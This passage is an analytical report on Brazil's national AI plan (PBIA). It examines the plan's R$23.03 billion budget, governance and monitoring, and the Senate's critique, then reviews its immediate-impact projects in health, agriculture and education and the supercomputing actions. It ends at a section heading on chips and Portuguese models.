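# Brazil's national AI plan (PBIA): the five axes and the immediate-impact actions

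## What the plan is, how it is funded and who checks it

The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) is the Brazilian federal government's plan for artificial intelligence for 2024 to 2028. Its motto is "AI for the Good of All" and its budget is R$23.03 billion. The first of its two parts is a list of short-term projects that apply existing AI tools to particular problems, such as transcribing remote medical consultations. The second is a set of 54 longer measures intended to build Brazil's own AI capacity. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinates the plan, and many other ministries, agencies and public banks carry out or finance parts of it.

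### Origins

MCTI issued an earlier AI policy, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, in April 2021. It set out principles and suggested actions in nine thematic areas, and by 2023 a revision was under way. In a presentation to the Senate, *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial*, Penna (2025) described the PBIA as more focused and concrete than the strategy, with five areas instead of nine. Caetano Penna is not a neutral judge, because he is a director of the Center for Strategic Studies and Management (CGEE), the research centre that helped MCTI write the plan.

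On 7 March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Council for Science and Technology (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia) for a national AI plan. The president heads the council, whose members include ministers and representatives of industry, universities and scientific societies. According to the final edition of the plan, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), Lula wanted technology that would improve citizens' lives and follow ethical, non-discriminatory principles. Over the next four months the drafters held six workshops with 300 participants and more than 30 meetings with individual institutions.

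The draft was still changing a week before its launch. In the minutes of the council's session on 23 July 2024 (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, 2024), the longer-term measures add up to 62. At that session, Hugo Torres do Val of the planning ministry told the council that it was crucial to be realistic about the actions, their objectives and their budgets. Six days later the council received the formal proposal, *IA para o Bem de Todos* (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, 2024), which had 54 measures. It listed eight more separately, without numbers or budgets, because nobody had yet settled who would pay for them. One of the eight was retraining for workers whose jobs automation threatens.

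MCTI and CGEE published the final edition in 2025. The two texts have the same structure and totals, but differ a good deal in the information they give about each action.

### Two kinds of action and five axes

MCTI calls the short-term projects "immediate-impact actions". Each is already under way or due to start very soon, and tackles one well-defined problem with AI tools that exist or are nearly ready, including commercial models adapted to Brazilian use. In the 2025 edition, MCTI adds that an action should use existing databases, bring measurable benefits (ideally within a year) and have precise indicators to track them. It should also be suitable for expanding or replicating elsewhere, and directly benefit the people who have the problem. The 2024 proposal contained 31 such projects and the final edition has 27.

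The 54 longer measures are called "structuring actions". They are meant to create what Brazil lacks, such as computing power, curated data or trained specialists, and MCTI expects most of their effects in the medium to long term. Their criteria are looser, and they can range from basic research to products close to use. They should involve several kinds of institution, favour renewable energy and support Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy the government launched in 2024. Both a supercomputer and a series of guides to responsible AI meet these criteria.

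MCTI sorts the structuring actions into five axes. Axis 1 covers computing infrastructure, data, language models and research. Axis 2 covers education and training, from schools to doctoral scholarships. Axis 3 is about AI inside government, Axis 4 about AI in companies, and Axis 5 about regulation and governance.

### The money

The budget is divided very unevenly among these parts. The number of actions in the table comes from the 2024 proposal; the budget figures are the same in both texts.

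| Part of the plan | Actions | Budget, 2024–2028 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-impact actions | 31 | R$435.04 million | 1.9% |
| Axis 1: Infrastructure and AI development | 13 | R$5.79 billion | 25.2% |
| Axis 2: Diffusion, training and qualification in AI | 8 | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% |
| Axis 3: AI for improving public services | 19 | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| Axis 4: AI for business innovation | 9 | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% |
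| Axis 5: Support for AI regulation and governance | 5 | R$103.25 million | 0.4% |
| Total | | R$23.03 billion | 100% |

Loans make up R$12.72 billion of the total, about 55%, according to a breakdown by source from the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia. The main lenders are BNDES, the national development bank, and Finep, the federal agency that finances research and innovation. Much of the lending falls under Axis 4, where a single line of industrial loans accounts for R$9.1 billion.

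The second-largest source is R$5.57 billion in grants from the FNDCT, the national science and technology fund, which also supplies part of the credit. The smaller sources are the annual federal budget (R$2.90 billion), the private sector (R$1.06 billion), state companies (R$0.43 billion) and other bodies (R$0.36 billion). This breakdown does not always match the funding listed for individual actions. The proposal names two state technology companies, Serpro and Dataprev, as the source of R$1 billion for a government-run cloud, more than twice what the breakdown attributes to all state companies. The council did not explain the gap, but perhaps it counted part of the R$1 billion as credit or budget money.

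FNDCT grants and annual budget money together come to R$8.47 billion, or 37% of the R$23.03 billion headline figure. The smaller sum is a better guide to what the federal government planned to spend rather than lend, but even that was not secure in 2024. A footnote to the breakdown marks the R$2.90 billion of annual budget money as a projection that each year's budget still had to confirm.

The grants have their own approval step, the fund's annual investment plan. In August 2025, more than a year after the launch, Hugo Valadares, a department director at MCTI, reported in a set of slides titled *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* that the FNDCT had created a dedicated AI programme. But several actions, including the large Portuguese-language models, could start only after the investment plan was approved, which he expected in the second half of 2025.

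One table in the same slides puts Axis 3 at R$1.96 billion instead of R$1.76 billion and the whole plan at R$23.23 billion, but the next slide goes back to R$23.03 billion. Valadares gave no reason for the extra R$200 million. It may come from a newer budget, since the table covers 2025 to 2029 and lists 13 actions under Axis 3 instead of 19. Or it may be left over from a draft, since the slides also use a name for Axis 5 that the council had replaced by 29 July 2024. The slides contain other slips too. The action counts for the five axes add up to 48, not the 54 that Valadares gives elsewhere, and one slide has R$14.7 billion for Axis 4. R$23.03 billion is the safer total because it appears in the 2025 edition and Penna used it before the Senate two months after the slides.

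### What the 2025 edition left out

In the 2024 proposal, a structuring action normally has a target, a budget and a named funder. Action 11, which funds national research institutes for AI, is typical. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia set a target of four interdisciplinary centres by 2028 and a budget of R$100 million from the FNDCT, through the research council CNPq. For scholarships and data-centre loans, however, the proposal leaves the targets to the agencies in charge.

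In the 2025 edition, Action 11 consists of a short description, a "challenge" (to consolidate a multidisciplinary network of excellence) and "expected impacts", such as greater research capacity and more trained researchers. It no longer includes the four centres, the 2028 deadline or the R$100 million. The 2025 edition also omits such details from the other actions in both annexes, which list the individual projects and measures.

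MCTI writes in the main text that the description of each structuring action includes a "Goal" with "specific and measurable objectives with defined deadlines", but the annexes contain no such heading. MCTI doesn't explain why. It does call the annexes provisional, and in a footnote it promises regular updates that readers can follow on the ministry's website. Until such updates supply targets, a reader who has only the official edition cannot tell whether an action is on schedule.

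MCTI itself still used some of the older targets after the launch. In August 2025 Valadares compared seven AI research institutes that CNPq was supporting with the "original" target of four, and he also measured several Axis 3 actions against their 2024 targets. The 2024 proposal therefore remains the best basis for judging delivery.

### Supervision and the progress count

The council's first design for supervising the plan had three levels: a higher council to set guidelines, an executive committee to manage the plan, and five thematic chambers, one for each axis. Business, universities and civil society would have seats on the top two levels, and private institutions could join the chambers. Some council members thought this too elaborate. In the July 2024 minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, Leandro Rosa dos Santos, a representative of technology producers and users,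 argued for using the existing council instead of creating a new one for each technology.

The Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation (CIT Digital), which sits within the federal administration, coordinates the plan's governance. A 2024 presidential decree created it as a consultative body to advise the president on digital policy. A 2025 resolution set up a working group for the PBIA under CIT Digital. MCTI chairs the group, which monitors the actions and proposes changes to the plan. The group must report once a year to CIT Digital's executive committee and to the National Council for Science and Technology.

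By November 2025 the group had 18 members. MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025) lists ministries, two presidential offices, a regulator, a state telecommunications company, funding agencies and CGEE, but no business association, university or civil society organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's premise of "participatory governance", under which academia, companies and civil society should take part in monitoring and evaluation. They have representatives on the national council, but those representatives receive a yearly report instead of following the work as it happens.

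The working group presented its monitoring dashboard on 25 November 2025. Of the 54 structuring actions, 25 had delivered results and another 15 had begun, for a total of 74%. Three months earlier, Valadares had reported that 31% of the plan's actions were complete or under way and that another 48% would start by the end of 2025. If the two counts use the same definitions, most of the promised launches took place on time.

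It is less clear what counts as a "result". MCTI did not define the term and gave only two examples, the upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer and the call for proposals for national research institutes. The call invites applications for funding, and any research comes later. The target set in 2024 was for the supercomputer to rank among the world's five most powerful within five years, but after the November 2024 upgrade it ranked 107th. Both examples are real steps, but an action can evidently be counted as a result long before it meets its target, so the figure of 25 should not be read as 25 completed actions.

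The count also depends on information that the participating agencies report themselves, using a form and method that CGEE developed, as Penna told the Senate. Finep, BNDES and CNPq finance actions in the plan and also sit on the group that monitors it. The agencies are the obvious source and their numbers may be right, but MCTI mentioned no outside check on what they enter.

At the November meeting, the group decided to meet every 60 days instead of monthly. It also scheduled quarterly bulletins and a January 2026 report on the plan's first year. It is unclear whether the group published that report, and the November 2025 count may well be out of date.

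### The Senate's evaluation

A more critical assessment came from the Senate, where standing committees choose public policies to evaluate and the science and technology committee chose AI for 2025. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), dated December and prepared by Senator Marcos Pontes as rapporteur, treats the 2021 strategy and the PBIA as two halves of one national policy. Pontes scored that policy on nine criteria, using official documents and the committee's public hearings. He found that it partly met eight: objectives, monitoring, legal basis, participation, organisational capacity, budgeting, coordination and accountability. He rated the ninth, risk management and internal control, "insufficiently" met because he found no systematic method for handling risks and no contingency plans for critical failures.

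The most common criticism concerns measurement. According to the Senado Federal report, the policy has no quantified targets with deadlines, no baseline for judging progress and no formal set of indicators. This is fair to the 2025 edition but too harsh on the plan as a whole, since the 2024 proposal has dozens of dated, numerical targets. Most of those targets also lack baselines, however. For example, the target of 500 industrial AI projects by 2028 is hard to judge without knowing how many such projects Finep and BNDES would have financed anyway.

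Pontes found no published table listing the plan's budget codes, authorised sums and actual spending for each year, and no public dashboard connecting spending with targets and deliveries. MCTI's new dashboard may not fill this gap, because the ministry described it only as a source on the progress of actions. A citizen can learn that the government planned R$1.76 billion for AI in public services, but can't easily find out how much of it was in any given year's budget.

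Pontes also found that the coordinating bodies lack clear powers. The documents do not establish whether these bodies can veto a decision, settle a dispute between ministries or make funding conditional on common standards, and there is no formal table of who is responsible for what. He thinks coordination without such powers tends to remain advisory, and CIT Digital's consultative status supports that view.

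The report ends with six recommendations for the committee to send to the president:

- a national dashboard of AI indicators, with public data broken down by region, theme and population group;
- multi-year funding for the AI research centres, tied to targets for their impact;
- technical and scientific training at federal institutes and state universities, with priority for the North, Northeast and Centre-West;
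- a permanent interministerial body to coordinate AI policy;
- rules on algorithmic audits and impact assessments;
- closer links with industrial policy, including incentives for companies whose products meet ethical and interoperability standards.

Pontes separately urged Congress to pass the pending AI bill, because the current policy rests largely on administrative acts that lack the stability of a law. A year later, coordination was still drawing criticism. In a November opinion article for the legal news site JOTA, *A IA brasileira não começa do zero, mas precisa de direção*, da Hora (2026) argued that the next presidential term needs to make the existing pieces of Brazilian AI policy work together rather than invent a policy.

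## The immediate-impact actions

The immediate-impact actions take a small share of the PBIA's budget, but they are the part of the plan closest to everyday life. Acting science minister Luis Manuel Rebelo Fernandes told senators at an October 2025 hearing that the government included them partly to counter public fears about AI by showing its benefits (transcript in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025).

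### Where the money goes

In the 2024 proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia listed 31 projects in seven areas, with a budget for each. Two of them belong to Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank, and have yearly budgets instead of totals. One runs until 2026 and the other has no end date. The budgets add up to the official total of R$435.04 million if both projects are counted for three years.

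| Area | Projects | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, trade and services | 6 | R$219.3 million | 50.4% |
| Health | 13 | R$97.5 million | 22.4% |
| Agriculture | 2 | R$85.7 million | 19.7% |
| Education | 6 | R$30.0 million | 6.9% |
| Environment | 1 | R$1.0 million | 0.2% |
| Social development | 1 | R$0.95 million | 0.2% |
| Public administration | 2 | R$0.7 million | 0.2% |

Four projects account for 82% of the money: a housing-finance system at Caixa (R$120 million), a loan to the chatbot company Take Blip (R$92.5 million), a chatbot for farmers (R$85 million) and diagnosis support in public hospitals (R$60 million). Ten other projects cost less than R$1 million each.

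Less than half of the total, about R$202 million, is annual budget money for ministries and other federal bodies. Caixa pays R$125.8 million for its own projects. FNDCT loans provide R$94 million, and FNDCT grants provide the remaining R$12.9 million.

### Health

The Ministry of Health has seven projects in the SUS, the public health service, with R$85.8 million between them. Their targets are the clearest on the list.

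| SUS project | Budget | Target in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription of remote consultations | R$2.53 million | Validated models in 6 months, use in teleconsultation systems in 1 year |
| Medicine purchasing | R$2.50 million | 10 health units in the first year, 50 in the second |
| Diagnosis support | R$60 million | 5 pilot hospitals in the first year, 20 hospitals in the second |
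| Oral health | R$5.29 million | Monitoring panel in up to 5 states in the first year and up to 27 in the second; biosensors for oral cancer |
| Billing anomalies | R$2.50 million | Validated algorithms in 6 months, first systems within a year, 27 states in the second year |
| Care of older people | R$9.62 million | Software platform in 36 months |
| Lawsuits over treatment | R$3.33 million | Validated algorithms in 3 months, working systems in 8 months |

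(The 27 "states" include the Federal District.)

The transcription project, Prontuário Falado ("spoken medical record"), turns the conversation in a remote consultation into clinical notes. MCTI and CGEE's *AI for the Good of All*, the plan's 2025 edition, lists more effective treatments and lower mortality among the project's expected impacts. Those are large effects to expect from better notes. The same wording appears under the diagnosis project, where it makes more sense, so its use for the transcription project may be a copying error.

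Diagnosis support accounts for 70% of the ministry's share. The system is meant to help doctors recognise strokes, pneumonia, breast cancer, tuberculosis, melanoma and other serious conditions faster and more accurately. If the deadline is counted from the July 2024 proposal, the system should have reached 20 hospitals by July 2026. But the target is only a number of hospitals, so the ministry could meet it without showing that diagnoses had improved.

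Three of the other systems are for administrators. The purchasing system forecasts demand for specialised medicines. The billing system looks for unusual patterns in hospital and outpatient claims, which may point to errors or fraud. The third deals with "judicialisation", the Brazilian term for patients suing the health service to get a drug or procedure. It should help officials manage these cases, prevent some of them and find alternative treatments.

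The last two actions involve more research. For the oral health project, the ministry is working with the research centre CNPEM and the Federal University of Minas Gerais on a panel for monitoring dental services and on sensors that help predict the course of oral cancer. The ministry is also developing a platform with the Federal University of Pernambuco for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and other dementias earlier. The platform's 36-month schedule would end in mid-2027.

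There is some evidence that AI is being used for medicine purchasing and lawsuits. At the October 2025 hearing, Ana Estela Haddad, the health ministry's secretary for information and digital health, said the ministry was already using AI in its central purchasing of 150 medicine items, some of which it has to buy a year ahead. In the Senado Federal transcript, Haddad puts the algorithms' "efficacy" at about 82% and credits them with saving money and reducing waste, but does not explain what the 82% measures or how much money the ministry saved. The figure could be the share of forecasts that fell within some margin, but it is hard to judge the benefit without a definition or a comparison with the old forecasting method. Haddad also mentioned generative AI for lawsuits, but ran out of time before giving details. Haddad did not link either example to a named project in the plan, though both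 closely match the plan's descriptions.

The evidence is weaker for diagnosis. Health minister Alexandre Padilha said in a speech in São Paulo on 3 September 2026 that the ministry had tested 80 AI tools for purposes such as managing queues, supporting diagnosis, monitoring disease and combining climate data with health data (Leite, 2026, *SUS testa 80 ferramentas de IA para ampliar acesso e humanizar atendimento*). Testing a tool is an earlier step than running it in 20 hospitals. It is also unclear whether the transcription system has reached SUS consultations, which should have happened by July 2025 on the same schedule.

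The remaining six health projects belong to companies that Finep finances, in some cases with universities or other partners. They cost R$11.7 million in total:

- Instor is building a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light and ozonised mist (R$1.7 million).
- Pipac and BhioSupply are working on a treatment for cancer in the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, in which ultrasound turns chemotherapy drugs into an aerosol (R$1.8 million).
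- Ah and the Federal University of Minas Gerais are developing a generative AI assistant for personalised primary care (R$3.7 million).
- AKST, the health insurer Unimed and the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná want to predict heart disease and strokes among customers of private health plans (R$1.2 million).
- Paipe is automating health-plan reimbursements with ANS, the regulator of private health insurance (R$2.8 million).
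- Phelcom is adding AI to a portable retina camera that attaches to a smartphone (R$500,000).

Phelcom's project is the only one of the six funded by a loan and the only one with a numerical target, which is three pilot trials. For the other five, the council listed hoped-for results, such as "greater response" to treatment, without figures or dates.

### Agriculture

ATER Digital, the third-largest project on the list, is an agriculture ministry chatbot meant to answer farmers' questions using climate, weather and land data. ATER is the Portuguese abbreviation for technical assistance and rural extension, the public service that advises farmers. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia set a target of reaching 1.5 million producers for R$85 million, or about R$57 per producer, but gave no deadline.

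The number of farmers reached is a weak measure for such a service. MCTI and CGEE expect it to raise productivity and farmers' incomes, cut costs and spread low-carbon techniques, but a farmer who asks the chatbot one question counts towards the 1.5 million even if none of this happens. Senators heard no presentation from the agriculture ministry at the October 2025 hearing, where it could have reported on progress, because its representative, Alaercio Londe da Silva, had a cold and a hoarse voice and attended only as a listener.

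The other agricultural project is much smaller. With a R$700,000 grant from Finep, the company Olho do Dono ("the owner's eye") estimates the weight of cattle from 3D camera images. Ranchers can then handle the animals less, which reduces stress and, according to the proposal, improves the meat. The company began with tests on 20 farms and was expanding them in July 2024.

### Education

Two projects receive most of the education money. One is Gestão Presente, the education ministry's R$20 million system for monitoring school attendance, intended to reduce dropout. MCTI and CGEE describe dropout as a severe problem, noting that only 46% of the poorest students complete basic education. The 2024 target is to develop a system with "high potential" for adoption by schools, but it does not specify how many schools should use it or how far dropout should fall.

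The second project, with R$7.5 million, checks invoices for the food that the national school-meals programme buys for about 40 million pupils. In 2024 the project aimed to ensure the food's quality, and the 2025 edition of the plan adds verifying its origin and preventing fraud. The ministry and FNDE, the federal education fund, were already rolling out the system in July 2024.

The Federal University of Alagoas is the first-named partner in four smaller projects, which cost R$2.45 million together:

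- a tool that helps teachers assess pupils' reading and writing (R$750,000);
- a system that predicts which school and university students may drop out, and what might protect them (R$500,000);
- a mathematics tutor for the first five years of school, designed for "unplugged" use (R$850,000);
- a support system that combines tutoring with positive psychology to improve learning and well-being (R$350,000).

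The targets for these four actions are for training adults. The literacy and mathematics tools each have a target of 30,000 teachers, and a note in the proposal suggests that these are the same people. The target for dropout prediction is 10,000 public managers, and the target for the well-being system is 5,000 teachers. The literacy budget works out to R$25 per teacher, which presumably also has to pay for the software. Either the training is very light or other partners are covering much of the cost.

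The mathematics project is also a poor fit for a list of immediate-impact actions. MCTI and CGEE want it to improve Brazil's results in PISA, the international test in which 30% of Brazilian students reached the minimum standard in mathematics, compared with 69% in OECD countries. PISA tests 15-year-olds, so a child who uses the tutor in the fifth year of school, at about age ten, will not take it for roughly another five years, after the plan has ended.

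Fernando de Barros Filgueiras, a director at the education ministry, spent his presentation at the October 2025 hearing on other parts of the plan, such as university places. He said the ministry also had "more specific" initiatives it could discuss, but he didn't describe any of these six.

### Public administration and social development

The two public administration projects receive the least funding of any area on the list and are much smaller than the government systems in Axis 3. One of them, Fiscaliza IA, is a R$500,000 project of the federal tax authority, Receita Federal. It uses large language models to classify disputes between taxpayers and the authority, search earlier rulings and find conflicting legal arguments. The aim is to decide cases faster and more consistently. The project was in a pilot phase in July 2024, and the council set no target for time savings.

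Atende IA has only R$200,000, but its target is easy to check and one of the most precise. The foreign ministry was to put a chatbot on the websites of 20 consulates by December 2024 to answer questions from Brazilians abroad in any language.

In social development, the platform Acredita no Primeiro Passo ("believe in the first step") is for people in CadÚnico, the federal register of low-income families. It maps their needs and directs them to training, job vacancies or help with starting a business. The council put its potential reach at 97 million people. The budget is R$950,000, about one centavo per person, so the 97 million is better read as the size of the register than as a forecast of users.

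### Business and the environment

Half of the immediate-impact budget goes to industry, trade and services, mainly because of two projects. One is a Caixa system, budgeted at R$40 million a year, that helps settle balances left on old housing-finance contracts. A public fund, the FCVS, covers these balances. Caixa was using the system internally in 2024 and might later offer it to other lenders.

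The other is Finep's R$92.5 million loan to Take Blip, which makes customer-service chatbots for companies. The product was already in commercial use when the council presented the plan. Take Blip must repay the loan, so unless it defaults, the cost to the public is also well below R$92.5 million.

Caixa's other three projects are tools for its own employees. One AI assistant helps branch staff find internal rules (R$417,000), and another explains housing credit to them (R$1.2 million a year). GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, helps the bank's programmers (R$1.76 million). The last project in this area is a R$1 million loan to Intelivix, whose software analyses millions of court cases to support legal work.

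Companies also run the only environmental project, in which Bioverse Labs and the cosmetics maker Natura use AI to locate plant species in the Amazon. The project has a R$1 million grant but no target for the area to cover or the number of species to locate.

### From 31 projects to 27

The 2025 edition omits all four Caixa projects. MCTI and CGEE divide the remaining 27 into 17 "new" actions and ten ongoing ones that Finep supports, but keep the old total of R$435.04 million. At 2024 prices, the 27 projects add up to about R$309.3 million, and Take Blip's loan makes up 30% of that.

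MCTI and CGEE do not explain the omission or the unchanged total. Other projects may have received more money, but the 2025 annex lists no individual budgets to confirm this. More likely, the drafters removed the projects and forgot to update the sum. Fernandes still used the R$435 million figure at the hearing in October 2025.

The edition's list of areas is similarly inconsistent. The main text names nine areas, but the annex contains projects in only seven, with none in work and employment or in defence, public security and cybersecurity. The 2024 proposal lists both as areas of unfunded projects, which is probably where the longer list comes from.

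### Ten projects without funding

Besides the 31 projects, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia listed ten that were still waiting for a funding source in July 2024. Fernandes told the Senate that the plan included only confirmed sources of money, at the request of the Casa Civil, the president's chief of staff's office. The ten were:

| Project | Institution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ProtegIA | Justice ministry and Federal Highway Police | Manage images and video from police body cameras |
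| Deforestation control | Environment ministry | Trace forest products and monitor compliance with environmental rules |
| Combating biopiracy | Environment ministry | Support wildlife inspections and check environmental licences |
| Resilient Green Cities | Environment ministry | Map green areas and urban heat islands |
| Rural Chat | Embrapa, the agricultural research company | Answer farmers' questions |
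| Emprega + | Labour ministry | Match job vacancies with registered jobseekers |
| Malha Fina IA | Comptroller General | Audit public accounts |
| SISSA | Education ministry | Reduce dropout in technical education |
| Graduate observatory | Education ministry | Follow graduates of federal technical schools |
| AI in university hospitals | Education ministry and the hospital company EBSERH | Support diagnosis from medical images |

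Some of these overlap with funded projects, so leaving them out may have avoided some duplication. Embrapa's chatbot resembles ATER Digital, and SISSA deals with the same problem as two of the education projects. But all three of the environment ministry's projects lacked funding, which left the plan's short-term list with nothing on deforestation, even though MCTI and CGEE name monitoring and preserving the Amazon as an area where AI could be particularly valuable. None of the ten appears in the 2025 annex.

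### Quick and measurable results

Under the plan's own criteria, the projects should produce quick, measurable results, but only eight of the 31 had a delivery deadline in 2024. These were the seven projects in the SUS and the consular chatbot. All of them except the platform for older people were meant to deliver something within the first year.

A bigger problem is that none of the 31 projects had a numerical target for an outcome, such as shorter tax disputes or fewer dropouts, even though MCTI and CGEE ask for metrics of outcomes and social impact as well as output. The numerical targets for 2024 are for how many places use a system or how many people it reaches or trains.

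The list also mixes projects at very different stages. The companies Take Blip and Intelivix already had products on or close to the market, so they meet the requirement for mature technology, but it is hard to say what the plan added. The oral-cancer biosensors still needed development. GitHub Copilot was ready to use, but it directly benefits a bank's programmers, while the criteria require a direct benefit for the citizens who have the problem.

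Officials have described delivery in broad terms. According to Serpro's *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, MCTI's Eliana Azambuja said at an event on 18 February 2025 that 31 immediate-impact actions were already "implemented". They can't all have been finished, because the plan had launched less than seven months earlier and the diagnosis project still had a second-year target ahead of it. Azambuja may have meant that all the projects had started. Eight months later, Fernandes said only that the R$435 million was going to actions "under way".

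Neither official gave results for individual projects, such as how many farmers use ATER Digital, how many schools have Gestão Presente, whether Fiscaliza IA has left its pilot phase or whether the consular chatbot reached 20 consulates. This information is also missing from MCTI's progress count, which leaves out the immediate-impact actions.

Caetano Penna of CGEE told the same Senate hearing that his centre had tried to give every action a target and a deadline, and that it holds monitoring indicators that are not in the published plan. He did not say whether this work covers the 23 immediate-impact projects that had no deadline in 2024.

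## Axes 1 and 4: computing, language models and business

Axes 1 and 4 account for R$19.58 billion, 85% of the PBIA's budget. The plan also relies mainly on them to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign technology. Axis 1 is meant to give Brazil its own computers, chips, software and language models, while Axis 4 is meant to help Brazilian companies supply and use AI. In the 2025 edition, MCTI acknowledges that the country relies on foreign suppliers for specialised AI hardware and that its computers are not adequate for developing large AI models.

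According to an April 2025 funding table on gov.br, FNDCT grants were to cover R$3.98 billion of Axis 1, or more than two-thirds, but only R$1.14 billion of Axis 4, about 8%. The government can therefore carry out most of Axis 1 by spending, while most of Axis 4 depends on companies wanting to borrow.

### The 13 actions of Axis 1

The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia divided Axis 1 into four programmes: infrastructure (Actions 1–6, R$3.0 billion), renewable energy (Action 7, R$500 million), data and software (Actions 8–9, R$1.4 billion) and research (Actions 10–13, R$873 million).

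| Action | Budget | Target in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI supercomputer | R$1.8 billion | Santos Dumont among the world's top five in 5 years |
| 2. Regional computing centres | R$125 million | More capacity at 5 centres in 2 years |
| 3. High-speed networks | R$52.4 million | All supercomputing centres linked by 2028 |
| 4. Equipment for research institutions | R$250 million | 25 projects in 5 years |
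| 5. Chips and computer nodes | R$765 million | 2 partnerships in 12 months, chips in 24, two full racks in 36 |
| 6. Sharing computers with developing countries | R$50 million | 30 joint projects by 2028 |
| 7. Renewable energy and efficient cooling | R$500 million | 42 projects in 5 years |
| 8. National software stack | R$292.5 million | Complete in 12 months |
| 9. Portuguese-language data and models | R$1.1 billion | A robust model in 12 months |
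| 10. Research funding | R$553 million | Set by the funding agencies |
| 11. National research institutes | R$100 million | 4 centres by 2028 |
| 12. National Institute of Informatics | R$120 million | Launch in 9 months |
| 13. Research with Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa | R$100 million | 100 projects by 2028 |

*Mais GPUs mais ciência*, a presentation by the national research and education network (RNP), divides computing work by model size. Large models train on the supercomputers of the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) and medium-sized ones at the regional centres, while small models run on a cloud of graphics processors that RNP operates.

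The energy programme builds on one of Brazil's advantages, since renewable sources supplied 89.2% of its electricity in 2023. But MCTI warns that new supercomputers and data centres could overload the grid. A proposed centre to monitor and promote sustainable AI was among three Axis 1 projects that still had no funding in 2024.

### Santos Dumont

Santos Dumont is LNCC's supercomputer in Petrópolis, in Rio de Janeiro state. It started in 2015 with 1.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) and reached 5.1 in 2019 with support from an oil consortium, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The latest upgrade added 17 petaflops under a US$19.4 million contract with Eviden, part of the French group Atos. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, was to pay about R$100 million for the upgrade.

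MCTI counts this upgrade among the plan's results, but the project began before the plan. LNCC and Eviden signed their memorandum on 27 March 2024, four months before the council received the proposal, according to LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. The upgrade cost only about a twentieth of Action 1's R$1.8 billion.

LNCC (2026) puts the machine's current capacity at up to 20 petaflops, while Agência Brasil, the federal news agency, puts it at 27. LNCC's figure is closer to the sum of the old capacity and the addition. The computer ranked 107th after the upgrade, far below the top five.

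Santos Dumont may not be the most powerful supercomputer in Brazil. In October 2025 Petrobras started up Harpia, a R$435 million machine for oil exploration. Petrobras Agency's *Petrobras puts the Harpia supercomputer into operation* (2025) credits Harpia with keeping the company in first place for computing capacity in Latin America. LNCC claims only that Santos Dumont is the region's most powerful computer for academic research.

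The 2025 edition keeps the "Top 5 Worldwide" ambition but describes Action 1 as the purchase of a specialised supercomputer and no longer mentions Santos Dumont. An order from MCTI (2025) named a commission of six LNCC members and two university researchers to draw up the specifications and the request for proposals. The government announced the purchase in August 2026, more than two years into the plan.

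### The August 2026 package

*RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026), a report for Agência Brasil, describes two large computing projects. One is a new supercomputer in Macaíba, near Natal in Rio Grande do Norte, at a science park linked to the state's federal university. The FNDCT will pay the cost of just over R$1 billion, and LNCC will carry out the project. Companies, universities, research institutions and governments will be able to use the supercomputer. The government chose the Northeast to reduce regional inequality and because renewable energy is abundant there. Operations should begin in late 2027, according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*.

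The other project is in Rio de Janeiro, where RNP will work with two Chinese companies, Huawei and iFlytek. It combines computing capacity with joint research, training, a "sovereign" software stack and a national language model. According to Vilela, it will cost R$1.276 billion in public money over five years and start in July 2027.

The Macaíba machine should reach 7,200 petaflops and rank among the world's ten most powerful. The 2024 target was higher, a place in the top five, and probably used a different measure. It referred to the TOP500 list, which ranks computers by a test in 64-bit arithmetic, the high precision that many scientific simulations need. AI models can work at much lower precision, at which the same chips do far more calculations per second. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), the tender terms from the foundation buying the machine for LNCC, makes 16-bit arithmetic compulsory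 and 64-bit only "desirable".

The price is another reason why it is misleading to compare the 7,200 petaflops with Santos Dumont's 27, as Vilela does. R$1 billion is about ten times the cost of the last Santos Dumont upgrade, for more than 400 times as many petaflops. Chips have improved since 2024, but not enough to explain the difference.

The top-ten claim can only be true of a narrower group, such as public research computers. FACC limits the machine, including its storage and network equipment, to 3 megawatts of power, while the largest private AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. FACC sets no minimum scores on the AI benchmarks that bidders must run, but compares the bidders with one another on results that combine speed and electricity use.

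Press totals for the whole package range from R$2.2 billion in Diário de Notícias to R$2.5 billion in Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). The Agência Brasil report gives no total, but its figures for the two computing projects add up to about R$2.3 billion, which is the safest figure for those projects. The lower press total may be that sum rounded down, and the higher one may include other items, such as chip development.

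It is unclear how much of this is additional to the 2024 budget. The supercomputer belongs to Action 1 and costs much less than the R$1.8 billion set aside for that action. The Rio project overlaps heavily with Actions 8 and 9, which together have R$1.39 billion, so it may be a new use of money already in the plan.

For Macaíba, the August announcement only opened a competition between suppliers. It is unclear whether FACC has signed a contract since, or whether RNP's agreement with the Chinese companies is binding yet.

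### Chips, software and Portuguese models

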